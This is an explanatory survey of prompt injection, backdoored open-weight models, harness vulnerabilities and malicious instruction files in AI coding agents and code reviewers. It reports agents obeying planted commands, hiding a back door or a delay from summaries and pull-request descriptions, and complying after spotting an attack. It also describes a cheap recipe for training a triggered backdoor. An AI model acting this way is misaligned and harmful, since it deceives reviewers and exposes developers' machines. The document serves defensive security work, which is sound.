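Quesma's tests asked for the harmful code in the prompt itself, so the 95% doesn't measure how likely a hostile comment in a repository is to take over a review model. In an indirect prompt injection, the model first has to mistake planted text for part of its instructions, and the tests skip this step. They show that once gpt-oss-20b treats a request as genuine, it usually fails to recognise a back door with a friendly name, and agrees to hide it from the person reading the summary. This is a danger for a developer who pastes a whole tutorial or bug report into the prompt.

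The tests are also weak evidence that cloud models are safer. Quesma made only a few spot checks of GPT-5, which appeared to resist the first attack but was sometimes misled by the second.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested something closer to a real injection. It put insecure instructions in comments inside unfinished web code and asked ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, to complete the code. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the results contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary programming tasks. However, the prompt again gave the models permission to follow the instructions, by telling them to complete every part marked by such a comment. The ordinary tasks also involved different programs, which probably explains some of the gap.

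Their screening of the generated code for weaknesses matters more for automatic review. Even the best single detector missed about a third of the vulnerable samples. Migdal recommends this kind of second check, and it seems worthwhile as long as nobody relies on it alone.

### Measured resistance to injection

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, includes the step that Quesma left out. An agent works in a simulated office with email, chat, bank and travel tools. The user gives it an ordinary task, and the attacker's instructions are in messages or files that the agent reads while doing it. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports AgentDojo results for 15 open-weight models, including the Qwen model that SRLabs had used. That model carried out the attacker's goal in 211 of 929 cases, or 22.7%. The average for all 15 models was 16.7%, close to the 19% of replays in which a small model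 followed attacks taken from real GitHub repositories.

These rates are far below 95%, but they come from a fixed, public attack. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a close relative of SRLabs' model, and the standard attack succeeded 26.9% of the time. An automated attacker that could revise its wording up to 800 times per task succeeded in 81.3% of tasks. Chen's *Qwen3.6 27B Instruct SecPO* reports that, on the undefended model, half of the successful attacks needed 13 attempts or fewer and cost no more than 43 cents. An attacker can rehearse like this on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no provider will notice the failed attempts.

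Smaller models seem easier to mislead, though their size may not be the cause. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to draft compliance paperwork. Three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters followed 84% to 90% of the attacks, while GPT-4o followed 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 followed 10.7%.

In other tests, larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Xu, Liu and Nakayama found that within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, larger models followed more injected instructions. The smallest Gemma 4 model did what the attacker wanted in 6 of 929 cases, and the 12-billion-parameter version did so in 357. The smallest model's limited ability probably explains part of the difference, since it also completed only 38% of its user's tasks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents and found no reliable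 link between vulnerability and size or ability. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 26.3% against GPT-5, which often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary part of the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition to attack 13 models, attributes resistance more to a model's family and training than to its general ability.

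A team should therefore look up results for the exact model it plans to run. Ordinary small models do appear worse at pointing out injections, though. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected injections from real web pages and found that they worked 4.2% of the time on small models and 0.6% on closed ones. The small models pointed out the injection in 4.8% of cases, and the closed models in 25.1%. A warning would be useful in a code review, but some models gave one and then followed the injected instruction anyway.

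### How to make a local model harder to mislead

Training can make a model more resistant to injected instructions. Chen and colleagues placed untrusted text in its own labelled slot and trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer as if the injected instruction weren't there. To make the training harder, they first had another model search for the most persuasive injections. After training, the standard attack never succeeded, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 81.3% to 8.8%, and the model did not get noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

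In a third set of attacks, the hardened model followed 7.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 8.1% and GPT-5.5 followed 20.8%. Each model ran in a different harness, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware can resist these attacks about as well as a good cloud model.

The protection works only if the harness puts untrusted text in the right slot. This is easy for a simple review hook, which can treat the whole change as untrusted. It is harder for a coding agent, which moves between the developer's requests, project guidance and strangers' code and has to choose the right slot for each.

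A plain warning in the prompt requires far fewer resources. On a difficult subset of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by explicitly telling the models not to obey instructions they found in files and tool output. The warning also made some models complete fewer of their normal tasks. Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by about 17 percentage points.

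The harness can also limit an agent's actions. CapLite, built by Xu, Liu and Nakayama, doesn't let the model read outside text until it has listed every action that changes something. Ordinary code then checks that the user's own request named the recipient, file or amount involved. None of 13,935 attacks across 15 models succeeded, but CapLite also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 50.2% to 29.0%.

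CapLite controls the model's actions but not what it writes, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants a certain sentence in the final answer. This matters for code review, where that sentence could be "no problems found".

### Altered weights

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. A team that downloads a model's weights from a public site also has to consider whether someone has changed them. Many developers also download adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for a particular job.

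*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada, July 2026) describes how one person at the security company AISLE altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each model learned to repair vulnerabilities normally, but to add an extra line containing a harmless message when the code belonged to the Linux kernel.

The training set had about 2,500 examples, and roughly a third of them contained the extra line. Many of the others showed the same bugs without the line in other C programs and other operating systems, so that the models would react specifically to Linux. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card and cost about $30.

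On 941 test prompts, all five models added the line to every kernel fix, including fixes to files they had never seen in training, and to nothing else. The fixes were still correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved them. No secret word triggers the behaviour, so searching the files for one wouldn't help.

The experiment shows that such a trigger is precise and takes little effort to create, but not that a dangerous change would be equally easy to hide. The test line printed the word "Hacked", which anyone reading the patch would notice, and a subtle vulnerability might be harder to teach the model. AISLE sells a security product that customers can run on their own premises with a model of their choice, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

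Mada's models wrote patches, but someone could presumably train a reviewer in the same way not to report one kind of flaw in one project. This might be even harder to detect, because reviewers that nobody has tampered with already miss so much. For example, when Claude overlooked the exposed bank identifiers, nobody had reason to suspect sabotage.

Mada advises teams to treat weights and adapters like any other untrusted software package, to prefer signed files with a known origin, and to test a model on the code an attacker would most want to reach. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher trained the model honestly. A cloud provider could also deliver a tampered model, but its customers don't risk downloading a copy that a stranger has modified. Using a second model from a different developer also helps, because one attacker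 is less likely to have altered both.

### Local servers that anyone can reach

A local model usually runs behind a server, which the hook or coding agent contacts over the network. Ollama, one of the most popular of these servers, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. But the usual set-up in Docker, which packages software in containers, opens the server to the network, and many tutorials recommend opening it so that the model can be used from another computer. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then connect to it.

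For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year, until February 2026. They found open Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses, 16,059 of them on the last day. The total overstates the number of machines because addresses change hands. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while 10.3% were open on at least 90 days. For five known vulnerabilities, fewer than 3% of the affected addresses ever moved to a fixed version.

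Many of the servers were at cloud and hosting companies, so the typical one was probably a rented machine. A laptop behind an office firewall is at less risk than a server that a team sets up to run one large model for everyone's hooks.

Strangers who find such a server can use its computing power and add, copy or delete models. Older versions also have flaws that let an attacker read files or run programs. An attacker could replace the review model with an altered one under the same name, and because the hooks would keep working, developers would have no reason to check. Making the server accessible only from the machine it runs on prevents this. A team that needs to share a server should restrict access with a login or a private network and install updates promptly.

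### Confidentiality against resistance

Running the review model locally keeps the code from the model provider, which is reason enough for some teams to do it. However, a cloud planner, a fallback to a cloud model or a coding agent with an open network connection can each expose some of the code.

In return, the team takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. Ordinary open-weight models are often less resistant to injection, although Chen's hardened model suggests that this isn't inevitable. The team also loses the central monitoring and abuse prevention that SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* contrasts with self-hosted models, and Migdal also counts this monitoring as an advantage of cloud models. Its value for code review is hard to estimate, because neither source gives figures for how many injections it stops, and a provider that watches for abuse of its service doesn't necessarily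 warn the developer whose repository contains the hostile comment.

A provider can also improve its defences overnight, whereas a model on a laptop doesn't change until someone replaces it. One advantage is that a team's own measurement of false alarms stays valid until then.

An advisory reviewer without tools, like drep's, therefore remains the safest choice for a local model. An agent that also fixes the code it reviews needs more protection, whether its model runs locally or remotely.

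Confidentiality and prompt injection also tend to matter most in different repositories. A bank's internal code is secret, but strangers can't open pull requests there, so hostile text has to arrive in an outside package, a copied example or a bug report. A public open-source project gains no confidentiality from a local model because its code is already public, but it has the most reason to choose a model that is hard to mislead, since anyone can submit changes.

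## Repositories that run code before the model is asked anything

When a developer opens a project, a coding agent's harness starts programs by itself, and files in the project can influence which ones. A hostile comment in a repository does harm only if a model follows it, but these programs run before the model has received any text. Training the model to resist injected instructions therefore doesn't help, and neither does running the model on the laptop.

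### From opening the folder to the first prompt

Suppose the online shop hires an agency to rebuild its checkout, and the agency sends over the finished project. A developer at the shop opens the folder in a coding agent to ask how the new code handles discounts. Products differ in the details, but start-up usually goes like this:

1. The developer opens the folder and the harness starts.
2. The harness runs Git to find the current branch and any changed files.
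3. It asks for project trust, the developer's one-time approval that lets the agent work in the folder and load its settings.
4. It loads the project's settings. These can include the agent's own hooks, which run a command at a set point in a session and are separate from Git's hooks.
5. It starts helper processes, often servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data.
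6. It accepts the first prompt, and the model gets to work.

Code can run during the Git inspection without anyone's consent. Once the user answers yes to the trust question, code can also run when the settings load or the helpers start, without any decision by the model.

### Code that runs before the trust question

On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents, under the name GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), each flaw let a repository's Git settings specify a command that the agent ran outside its sandbox without asking for approval.

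The best-documented of these settings saves time in large projects by letting Git get the list of changed files from a helper program instead of checking every file. The repository's settings specify that program, and Git starts it whenever someone requests the list of changes, which a coding agent does almost immediately. Anthropic counts this request among the read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking for permission, which is accurate unless someone has tampered with the settings.

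In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the attacker's command ran before the developer accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the developer logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke. Two of the eight flaws were in code review features: goose's review command, which ran the attacker's program before it contacted a model, and Claude Code's cloud review.

| Agent | Status when Manifold published |
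|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Still open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 on the command line, and in the desktop versions |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Still open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Still open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Still open in 1.0.13 |

Other researchers found these problems too. OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups with the three vulnerabilities it published for Codex that day. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates of earlier ones. If several teams found the same flaws within weeks, attackers could have found them too.

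Microsoft's editor VS Code had the same flaw until 2021, when Microsoft changed it to run no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic has repaired Claude Code several times. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, which Nizry wrote for the software company Sonar, describes the first repairs. Version 2.0.34 no longer requested the list of changes from Git before asking whether the user trusted the folder, but it still ran five other Git commands first. One of them could start a program of the attacker's choice through Git's signature checking. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71 in December 2025. In June 2026, Manifold found that the original behaviour had come back.

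paddo blames the type of repair. Going by Manifold's wording, Claude Code now removes dangerous settings each time it calls Git, instead of waiting for the developer's approval. Every new feature that calls Git then has to do the same, and the cloud review evidently missed a setting. The vulnerabilities in Codex involved three different Git settings, so any list of dangerous ones is likely to keep growing. VS Code's solution needs no list, and it costs very little, since the agent only has to wait a few seconds longer to learn the name of the branch.

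In his own test of Claude Code 2.1.259, paddo found that the start-up flaw was fixed in non-interactive mode. He didn't test the cloud review.

### Why an archive is riskier than a clone

The shop receives the agency's Git settings along with the project if the agency delivers it as a zip archive or through a shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick, but not if the shop clones it.

All the demonstrations in Manifold's report used a zip archive. This makes the attack much narrower than the headlines suggest, because nobody can carry it out just by publishing a repository and waiting for people to clone it. However, as paddo points out, people tend to hand an agent things like a client's archive or a colleague's folder.

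Cloning has not always been safe either, and most of the exceptions involve Cursor. *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a flaw in Cursor versions before 2.5, where an attacker could hide a second Git repository, with its own hooks, in a subfolder of an ordinary one. The outer repository treats the inner one as normal files, so a clone also copies the hooks.

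Cursor on Windows also looked for the Git program inside the project folder, among other places, so a cloned project could supply its own. The security firm Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and published the details seven months later, when Cursor still hadn't patched it, according to The Hacker News (2026). Manifold found that a cloned repository could also run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the user was asked whether to trust the repository, even with the sandbox switched on. Within three days, Cursor stopped commands from running before the trust prompt, but it closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*).

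More importantly, the clone rule covers only Git's settings. A coding agent's project settings are usually ordinary files in the repository, so cloning copies them along with the code. Nizry found that Claude Code used to run commands from such a file before showing its trust prompt. Version 2.0.71 fixed that too, and most agents now wait for the developer's answer before loading these files.

### Code that runs after the developer says yes

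Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examined the next stage of start-up and found that a trusted project could run code in both Codex and Claude Code before the developer had typed anything.

In Codex, a repository could run code through the project's MCP settings, which specify programs to start on the developer's machine as local MCP servers. Codex started these programs as soon as the project opened, even if the model never used them. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change where the computer looks for programs. When the harness then ran Git for its own operations, it ran a program named Git from the repository instead. This program could pass each request on to the real Git, so the session looked normal.

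Datadog chose these routes partly because Codex had already closed the obvious one, hooks. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has required users to approve hooks separately from trusting the project. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact text. Hooks that a company manages centrally are exempt.

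A hook's definition often contains little more than an event and the name of a script. Suppose the shop's developers approve a hook that runs a price-checking script after every edit. If someone later replaces the script's contents, the definition stays the same, so Codex runs the new version without asking for approval again. Codex could include the script in the fingerprint, but the script may call other files or installed packages, which can also change. Approval still prevents a new hook from appearing unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee that an approved hook will keep doing the same thing.

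### Plugin4Shell

Plugins, the add-ons that developers install from a marketplace, have a similar problem. They run with the developer's permissions. The marketplace pins each plugin to one commit, identified by a 40-character hash, to stop its owner from changing it after a review. Every installation should then contain the reviewed code.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains that Git allows branch names that look like commit hashes, and when the two conflict it may use the branch instead of the commit. Someone who controls the plugin's repository could use this to deliver different code while the agent reported the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result. The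 agent can prevent this by comparing the downloaded code with the pin and stopping if they differ.

AIR Security calls this a zero-click attack. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) points out that this is true if plugins update automatically. Otherwise the attacker has to wait for the user to install or update the plugin. The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository, which is a real obstacle, though perhaps smaller than it sounds. AIR Security had earlier counted 925 skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) whose repositories outsiders could take over or had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents.

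Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, since the missing check belongs in the agent. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid hash-like branch names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. AIR Security sells a vetted marketplace, so it benefits when companies distrust open ones.

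### How many flaws a harness can have

Individual disclosures don't measure how common such flaws are. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the published security advisories for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's machine with access to files, the command line and saved passwords. The project published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day.

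The researchers could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of the vulnerabilities, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group, with 77 cases, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and 30 allowed command injection. These are ordinary programming mistakes, but in a harness they affect the code that separates untrusted text from the user's whole computer. In one of the paper's examples, a permission check runs after the action it should have prevented, much like a trust question that appears after Git has already run the attacker's program.

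Standard code scanners missed most of these flaws. Of the 217 advisories held out for testing, Semgrep flagged 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. With new rules written for agents, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was lenient, though, because any alert in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection.

On OpenClaw's current code, the improved scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 alerts. One reviewer checked 50 of them and found that 6, or 12%, matched the problem the rule describes. At that rate, a team would have to read about eight alerts to find one worth investigating, so scanning a harness before installing it isn't practical for most users.

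OpenClaw is a single general-purpose assistant, so these counts can't be applied directly to coding agents. A large number of advisories may also mean that many people are looking for vulnerabilities. *Takedown* (2025) covers more products in less depth. It examined eight coding agents, found 15 security issues, and demonstrated arbitrary command execution in five agents and data theft through four.

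### Can developers judge which projects to trust?

Vendors tell developers to open only projects they trust. In May 2026, *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026) reported tests by the security company Adversa AI of how Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI handle that decision. Each tool started a project's own MCP servers once the developer accepted the trust prompt, and each preselected the accepting answer. Anthropic declined the report. In its view, trusting a folder means consenting to the project's entire configuration, so Claude Code had worked as designed.

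This is reasonable up to a point. Developers already execute other people's code every day when they run a project's tests or install its packages. Someone who trusts a project enough to run its tests takes little extra risk by letting the agent start its helpers. Extra questions might also just teach people to click yes faster.

Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's security boundary but objects that the permission prompt doesn't explain what the developer is agreeing to. Only Gemini CLI listed the servers it was about to start. Claude Code asked for permission to read, edit and execute "files here", although a helper process can open any file the user can. Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, but in Adversa AI's test the project's own settings could give that approval in advance.

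An earlier advisory for Claude Code supports the objection. *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, as reposted by Vulners, treated an older version of the trust question as a vulnerability because the wording didn't make clear that answering yes allowed the agent to execute files without further confirmation. By that standard, whether a user who answers yes has consented depends on how the question was worded.

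Datadog's criticism goes further, since even a clearer question wouldn't help someone who can't know the answer. A project can run code through hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, environment variables or an ordinary program with a familiar name. A reviewer has to check all of these because an attacker needs only one. Datadog offers a search for suspicious settings but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe.

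Datadog, which also sells a tool for detecting such attacks, didn't measure how often developers misjudge a project, but real attacks suggest they can be fooled. In a campaign called Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran the attackers' code. Candidates have a strong reason to agree, because refusing to open the test project presumably loses them the interview. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a worm called Miasma used the automatic settings of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, to start the same malicious program.

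A developer's trust in a folder can also become outdated, because Claude Code saves the answer to its trust prompt and a later pull can bring new settings into a folder trusted months ago. The prompt may never appear when an AI reviewer runs in a commit hook, because Claude Code skips it when a script runs the tool without a terminal session. A merged change to the agent's settings can then be as risky as a change to a hook framework's list of checks.

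The vendors' rule therefore works best for a team's own repositories, if someone reviews changes to the agent's settings as carefully as changes to the code. Most developers don't have time to make the judgment the rule requires about a stranger's project. It also doesn't excuse the flaws Manifold found, since some of them let code run before the developer had agreed to anything.

### Disposable environments

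Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. If a developer wouldn't run that script on a laptop, the project should be opened in a disposable environment, meaning a container or virtual machine created for one job and deleted afterwards. That environment should hold no server keys, cloud logins or other projects, so that hostile code, which can still run there, has access to little worth stealing.

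Unlike a list of dangerous settings, this protects against routes nobody has discovered yet. drep's isolated reviewer applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

The developer has to set up the environment and shouldn't rely on a container definition that comes with the project, because Datadog includes those among the things that can run code. The agent also needs access to its model, which for a cloud model means keeping at least one credential inside the environment, preferably a separate one with a low spending limit. Restricting network access to the model provider and a few package servers makes it harder to send data out.

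The main drawback of isolated environments is inconvenience. Tests may need a private package server or a database, and an attacker could steal any login the developer adds to make them work. Forte Group's *When Nothing in the Repository Appears Malicious* warns that isolation slows delivery and that the right balance will differ between a team of five and an organisation of five hundred, but it gives no figures. A reasonable compromise is to use isolated environments for archives, job-interview tasks and unfamiliar open-source projects, and to keep working on the team's own code as usual.

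An easier measure for Claude Code is to block MCP servers defined by repositories. An administrator can do this with a settings file outside the project, which nothing in a clone can override. Adversa AI recommends this even for individual developers, but it wouldn't have stopped the fake Git program in Datadog's test.

If the shop's developer moves work out of the environment by copying the agency's whole folder back to the laptop, the original `.git` directory comes with it, and the next agent to open the folder may run whatever that directory's settings specify. It is safer to copy only the source files the shop needs into a repository of its own, and to read any agent settings among them first.

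## Hidden commands in the instruction files that coding assistants obey

Even if the shop copies only the source files it needs from the agency's archive, one of them may be an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules. The file is plain text and runs nothing by itself, so a malicious instruction in it does harm only if the model follows it, as models often have in tests.

### Why these files carry more weight than a comment

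Teams write instruction files to avoid repeating themselves in every request. The shop's file might include the command that runs the tests, a request for prices in whole cents, and a ban on editing the old checkout.

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads at most one instruction file from each folder, from the top of the project down to the developer's current folder, and joins them into one text. Files closer to the current folder come later in the text and override earlier ones. Claude Code reads the instruction files in and above the working folder when a session starts, and reads those in subfolders when it opens a file there. Anthropic says the model receives the text as a user message, directly after the company's own standing instructions.

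The file therefore enters the same part of the model's input as the developer's requests, where training like that of Chen's hardened Qwen model offers no protection. A command also looks less out of place in an instruction file than in a code comment, because the whole file consists of instructions.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) put the same hostile request in five places in small Python projects and ran each version 15 times, with permissions limited to what the task needed. The agents carried out the request 11 times when it was in AGENTS.md, 7 times when it was in the README or a skill file, and 4 times when it was in a source comment or the test output. The samples are small. An attacker benefits from the gap whatever its cause, but part of it may arise because the harness always loads AGENTS.md, whereas an agent has to open the other files or run the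 tests.

### The AIShellJack experiment

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025, revised April 2026) reports the first large test of this weakness. The team took five instruction files from a public GitHub collection with more than 33,000 stars. For each file, they chose the most-starred small project they found on GitHub on the same subject. The projects had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code.

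Liu and colleagues then prepared 314 hostile tasks, or payloads, and inserted them into the files one at a time. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers do, such as listing a machine's files, creating user accounts and copying passwords. The team adapted them from a library that companies use to test their security monitoring. The researchers removed words like "adversary" that would have revealed the purpose, and presented each task in plain, visible text as a compulsory debugging step.

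A script opened each project in Cursor or in VS Code with GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and gave it three minutes. Both editors ran with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor also ran in Auto mode, which selects the model automatically. The agents could run any command without asking for permission.

A program judged each attack by comparing the commands the editor had run with the expected one. It counted the attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if fewer matched but at least one of them was more than routine set-up. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and put the program's accuracy at 99.1%. In 89.6% of the successful attacks, the editor had carried out the whole task.

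Cursor in Auto mode followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the payloads, depending on the project. On the one project where the team tried every combination, rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini to 83.4% for Cursor in Auto mode. With the same Claude model, Cursor followed 69.1% and Copilot 52.2%, so the rate depended on the harness as well as the model.

These rates come from models that the team chose in May 2025 and that vendors have since replaced. Each test ran only once. An editor that required approval before running commands would have let the developer refuse them.

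Two smaller tests help explain the high rates. The team tested 20 of the payloads with each of five developer requests, and 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded each time, even when the request had nothing to do with the rules. The wording of the payload mattered far more. In two versions that no longer presented the task as compulsory, the number of successful attacks fell to 0 of 20 in one and 1 of 20 in the other. So the editors followed text that sounded like project policy, but they didn't run every command they read.

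### Newer models still defer to the file

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested a less conspicuous kind of instruction in October 2026 (*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, 2026). Their planted text told the agent to replace a well-known software package with one the attacker controls. The team used harmless stand-in packages on a private server, and the agents again worked without asking for approval.

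Cursor imported the attacker's package in 69% to 98% of programming tasks, depending on the package and the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 31% to 59% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands did so in 39% to 98%.

Comparing these figures with AIShellJack's doesn't show whether agents have become safer, because the attacks differed. Wang's team used an automated search to refine the wording, and an unfamiliar package name is easier to mistake for a project rule than a command that copies passwords. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports lower rates for hostile text in emails, files and web pages. Codex followed it in 23.3% of 30 cases and Claude Code in 16.7%, though those cases involved different tasks and goals.

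Most of Wang's tasks asked for a single new file. On 43 tasks that changed existing projects, the attack's success rate fell to 18.6%. The paper attributes the drop to the planted text making up a smaller share of what the model reads. Another likely reason is that existing files already import the genuine package. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a team working in a large repository.

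The team also read through Claude Code's work on 87 tasks involving one popular package:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Cited the planted rule and complied | 22 |
| Recognised the rule as an attack and complied anyway | 3 |
| Complied without mentioning the rule | 2 |
| Used the attacker's package, then went back to the genuine one when the import failed | 33 |
| Refused because the rule looked suspicious | 16 |
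| Ignored the rule without comment | 11 |

Only the first three rows count as successful attacks, a success rate of 31%. But Claude Code initially obeyed in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%. In more than half of those, the attack failed only because the package wasn't installed and the agent didn't try to install it.

### How much the developer's request matters

The developer's request made little difference in AIShellJack because the agent read the instruction file for every task. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) that the request matters much more when the hostile content is somewhere the agent only sometimes looks.

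The researchers took 20 real repositories and added code that sent a system file to a mock attacker's server. The code was in a build file for installation tasks and in a test file for all other tasks. In each repository, they tested every combination of four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of extra guidance and two ways of placing the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4.

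| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Running the tests was about five times as dangerous as fixing a bug, although the hostile code was in the same kind of file. An agent that runs every test also runs the hostile one, but it may need to run only a few tests to fix a bug. A developer who ran the tests by hand would have triggered the attack too. An agent could have read the file first and warned the developer, but it rarely did.

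The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. The researchers collected prompts from screenshots on social media, sorted them into 15 styles and picked the three that differed most from a neutral request in a preliminary trial. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the neutral wording, 26.5% with vague requests full of typing errors, 21.1% with chatty ones and 20.5% with very short, indirect ones. Only the short style differed significantly from the neutral one, with 29% lower odds of a successful attack (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.98).

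Even this result is shaky, because the styles were chosen for being the most distinctive in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences. The result also wouldn't stay statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Short requests aren't a useful defence anyway, because the share of completed tasks also fell, from 62.3% to 54.7%. In one example, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the hostile tests.

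Adding written security rules to the agent's guidance raised warnings from 10.5% of runs with no extra guidance to 14.8%, but the attacks succeeded about as often as before (22.6% and 22.3%). Zhu and colleagues note that the warning often came too late to stop the code.

The choice of harness had a larger effect than either. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.6% of the time in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, another coding agent. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was only 6.6%, but the study recorded no completed tasks in those 610 runs. The agent may often have stopped early, or the measurement of completed tasks may have failed, so the low rate is poor evidence that Claude Code is safer.

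### A dependency that writes its own instructions

An instruction file can also appear without anyone adding it to the repository. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks software to find weaknesses, did this to Codex in 2025. The team wrote a malicious library and a tiny program that depended on it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with no internet access.

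During the build, the library detected that it was running under Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex then dropped the developer's request, added a five-minute delay to the program, and opened a pull request whose description mentioned only the greeting. A comment in the code also led the model that wrote the summary to leave out the delay. Git wasn't tracking the new AGENTS.md, so the pull request didn't include it.

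NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that assessment fair.

OpenAI is right that the library already had enough access to cause the delay without an agent. It was running its own code, so it could have written the delay into the program's source or waited five minutes whenever the program called it. On a laptop without a sandbox, it could also have stolen the developer's keys.

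The argument is weaker where the agent can reach something the dependency can't. Suppose the shop uses a library only for testing and runs it in a container without credentials. The library never becomes part of the finished website, but the agent's pull request leaves the container, and removing the library later won't undo a merged change. The library's author could try to edit the shop's code directly, but would have to prepare the edit without seeing that code. An agent can fit the change to the project and write a plausible description of it. It may also have a repository token the library lacks.

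NVIDIA's demonstration supports only part of this. NVIDIA used one toy program and reported no success rate, and anyone who read the changed lines would have seen the delay. The misleading description is the more serious finding because it makes a reviewer less likely to read those lines.

The attack might be harder to trace in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a change to the main CLAUDE.md during a session normally takes effect in the next session, unless the developer reloads the file or compacts the conversation. A file that a dependency wrote on Monday could therefore start influencing the agent on Tuesday, during unrelated work.

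### Reviewing the file before it takes effect

Code hosts let a team name code owners, people who must approve any change to particular files. Requiring their approval for instruction files prevents someone from slipping a new instruction into a large pull request about something else. There seem to be no published figures on how many hostile instructions the owners notice.

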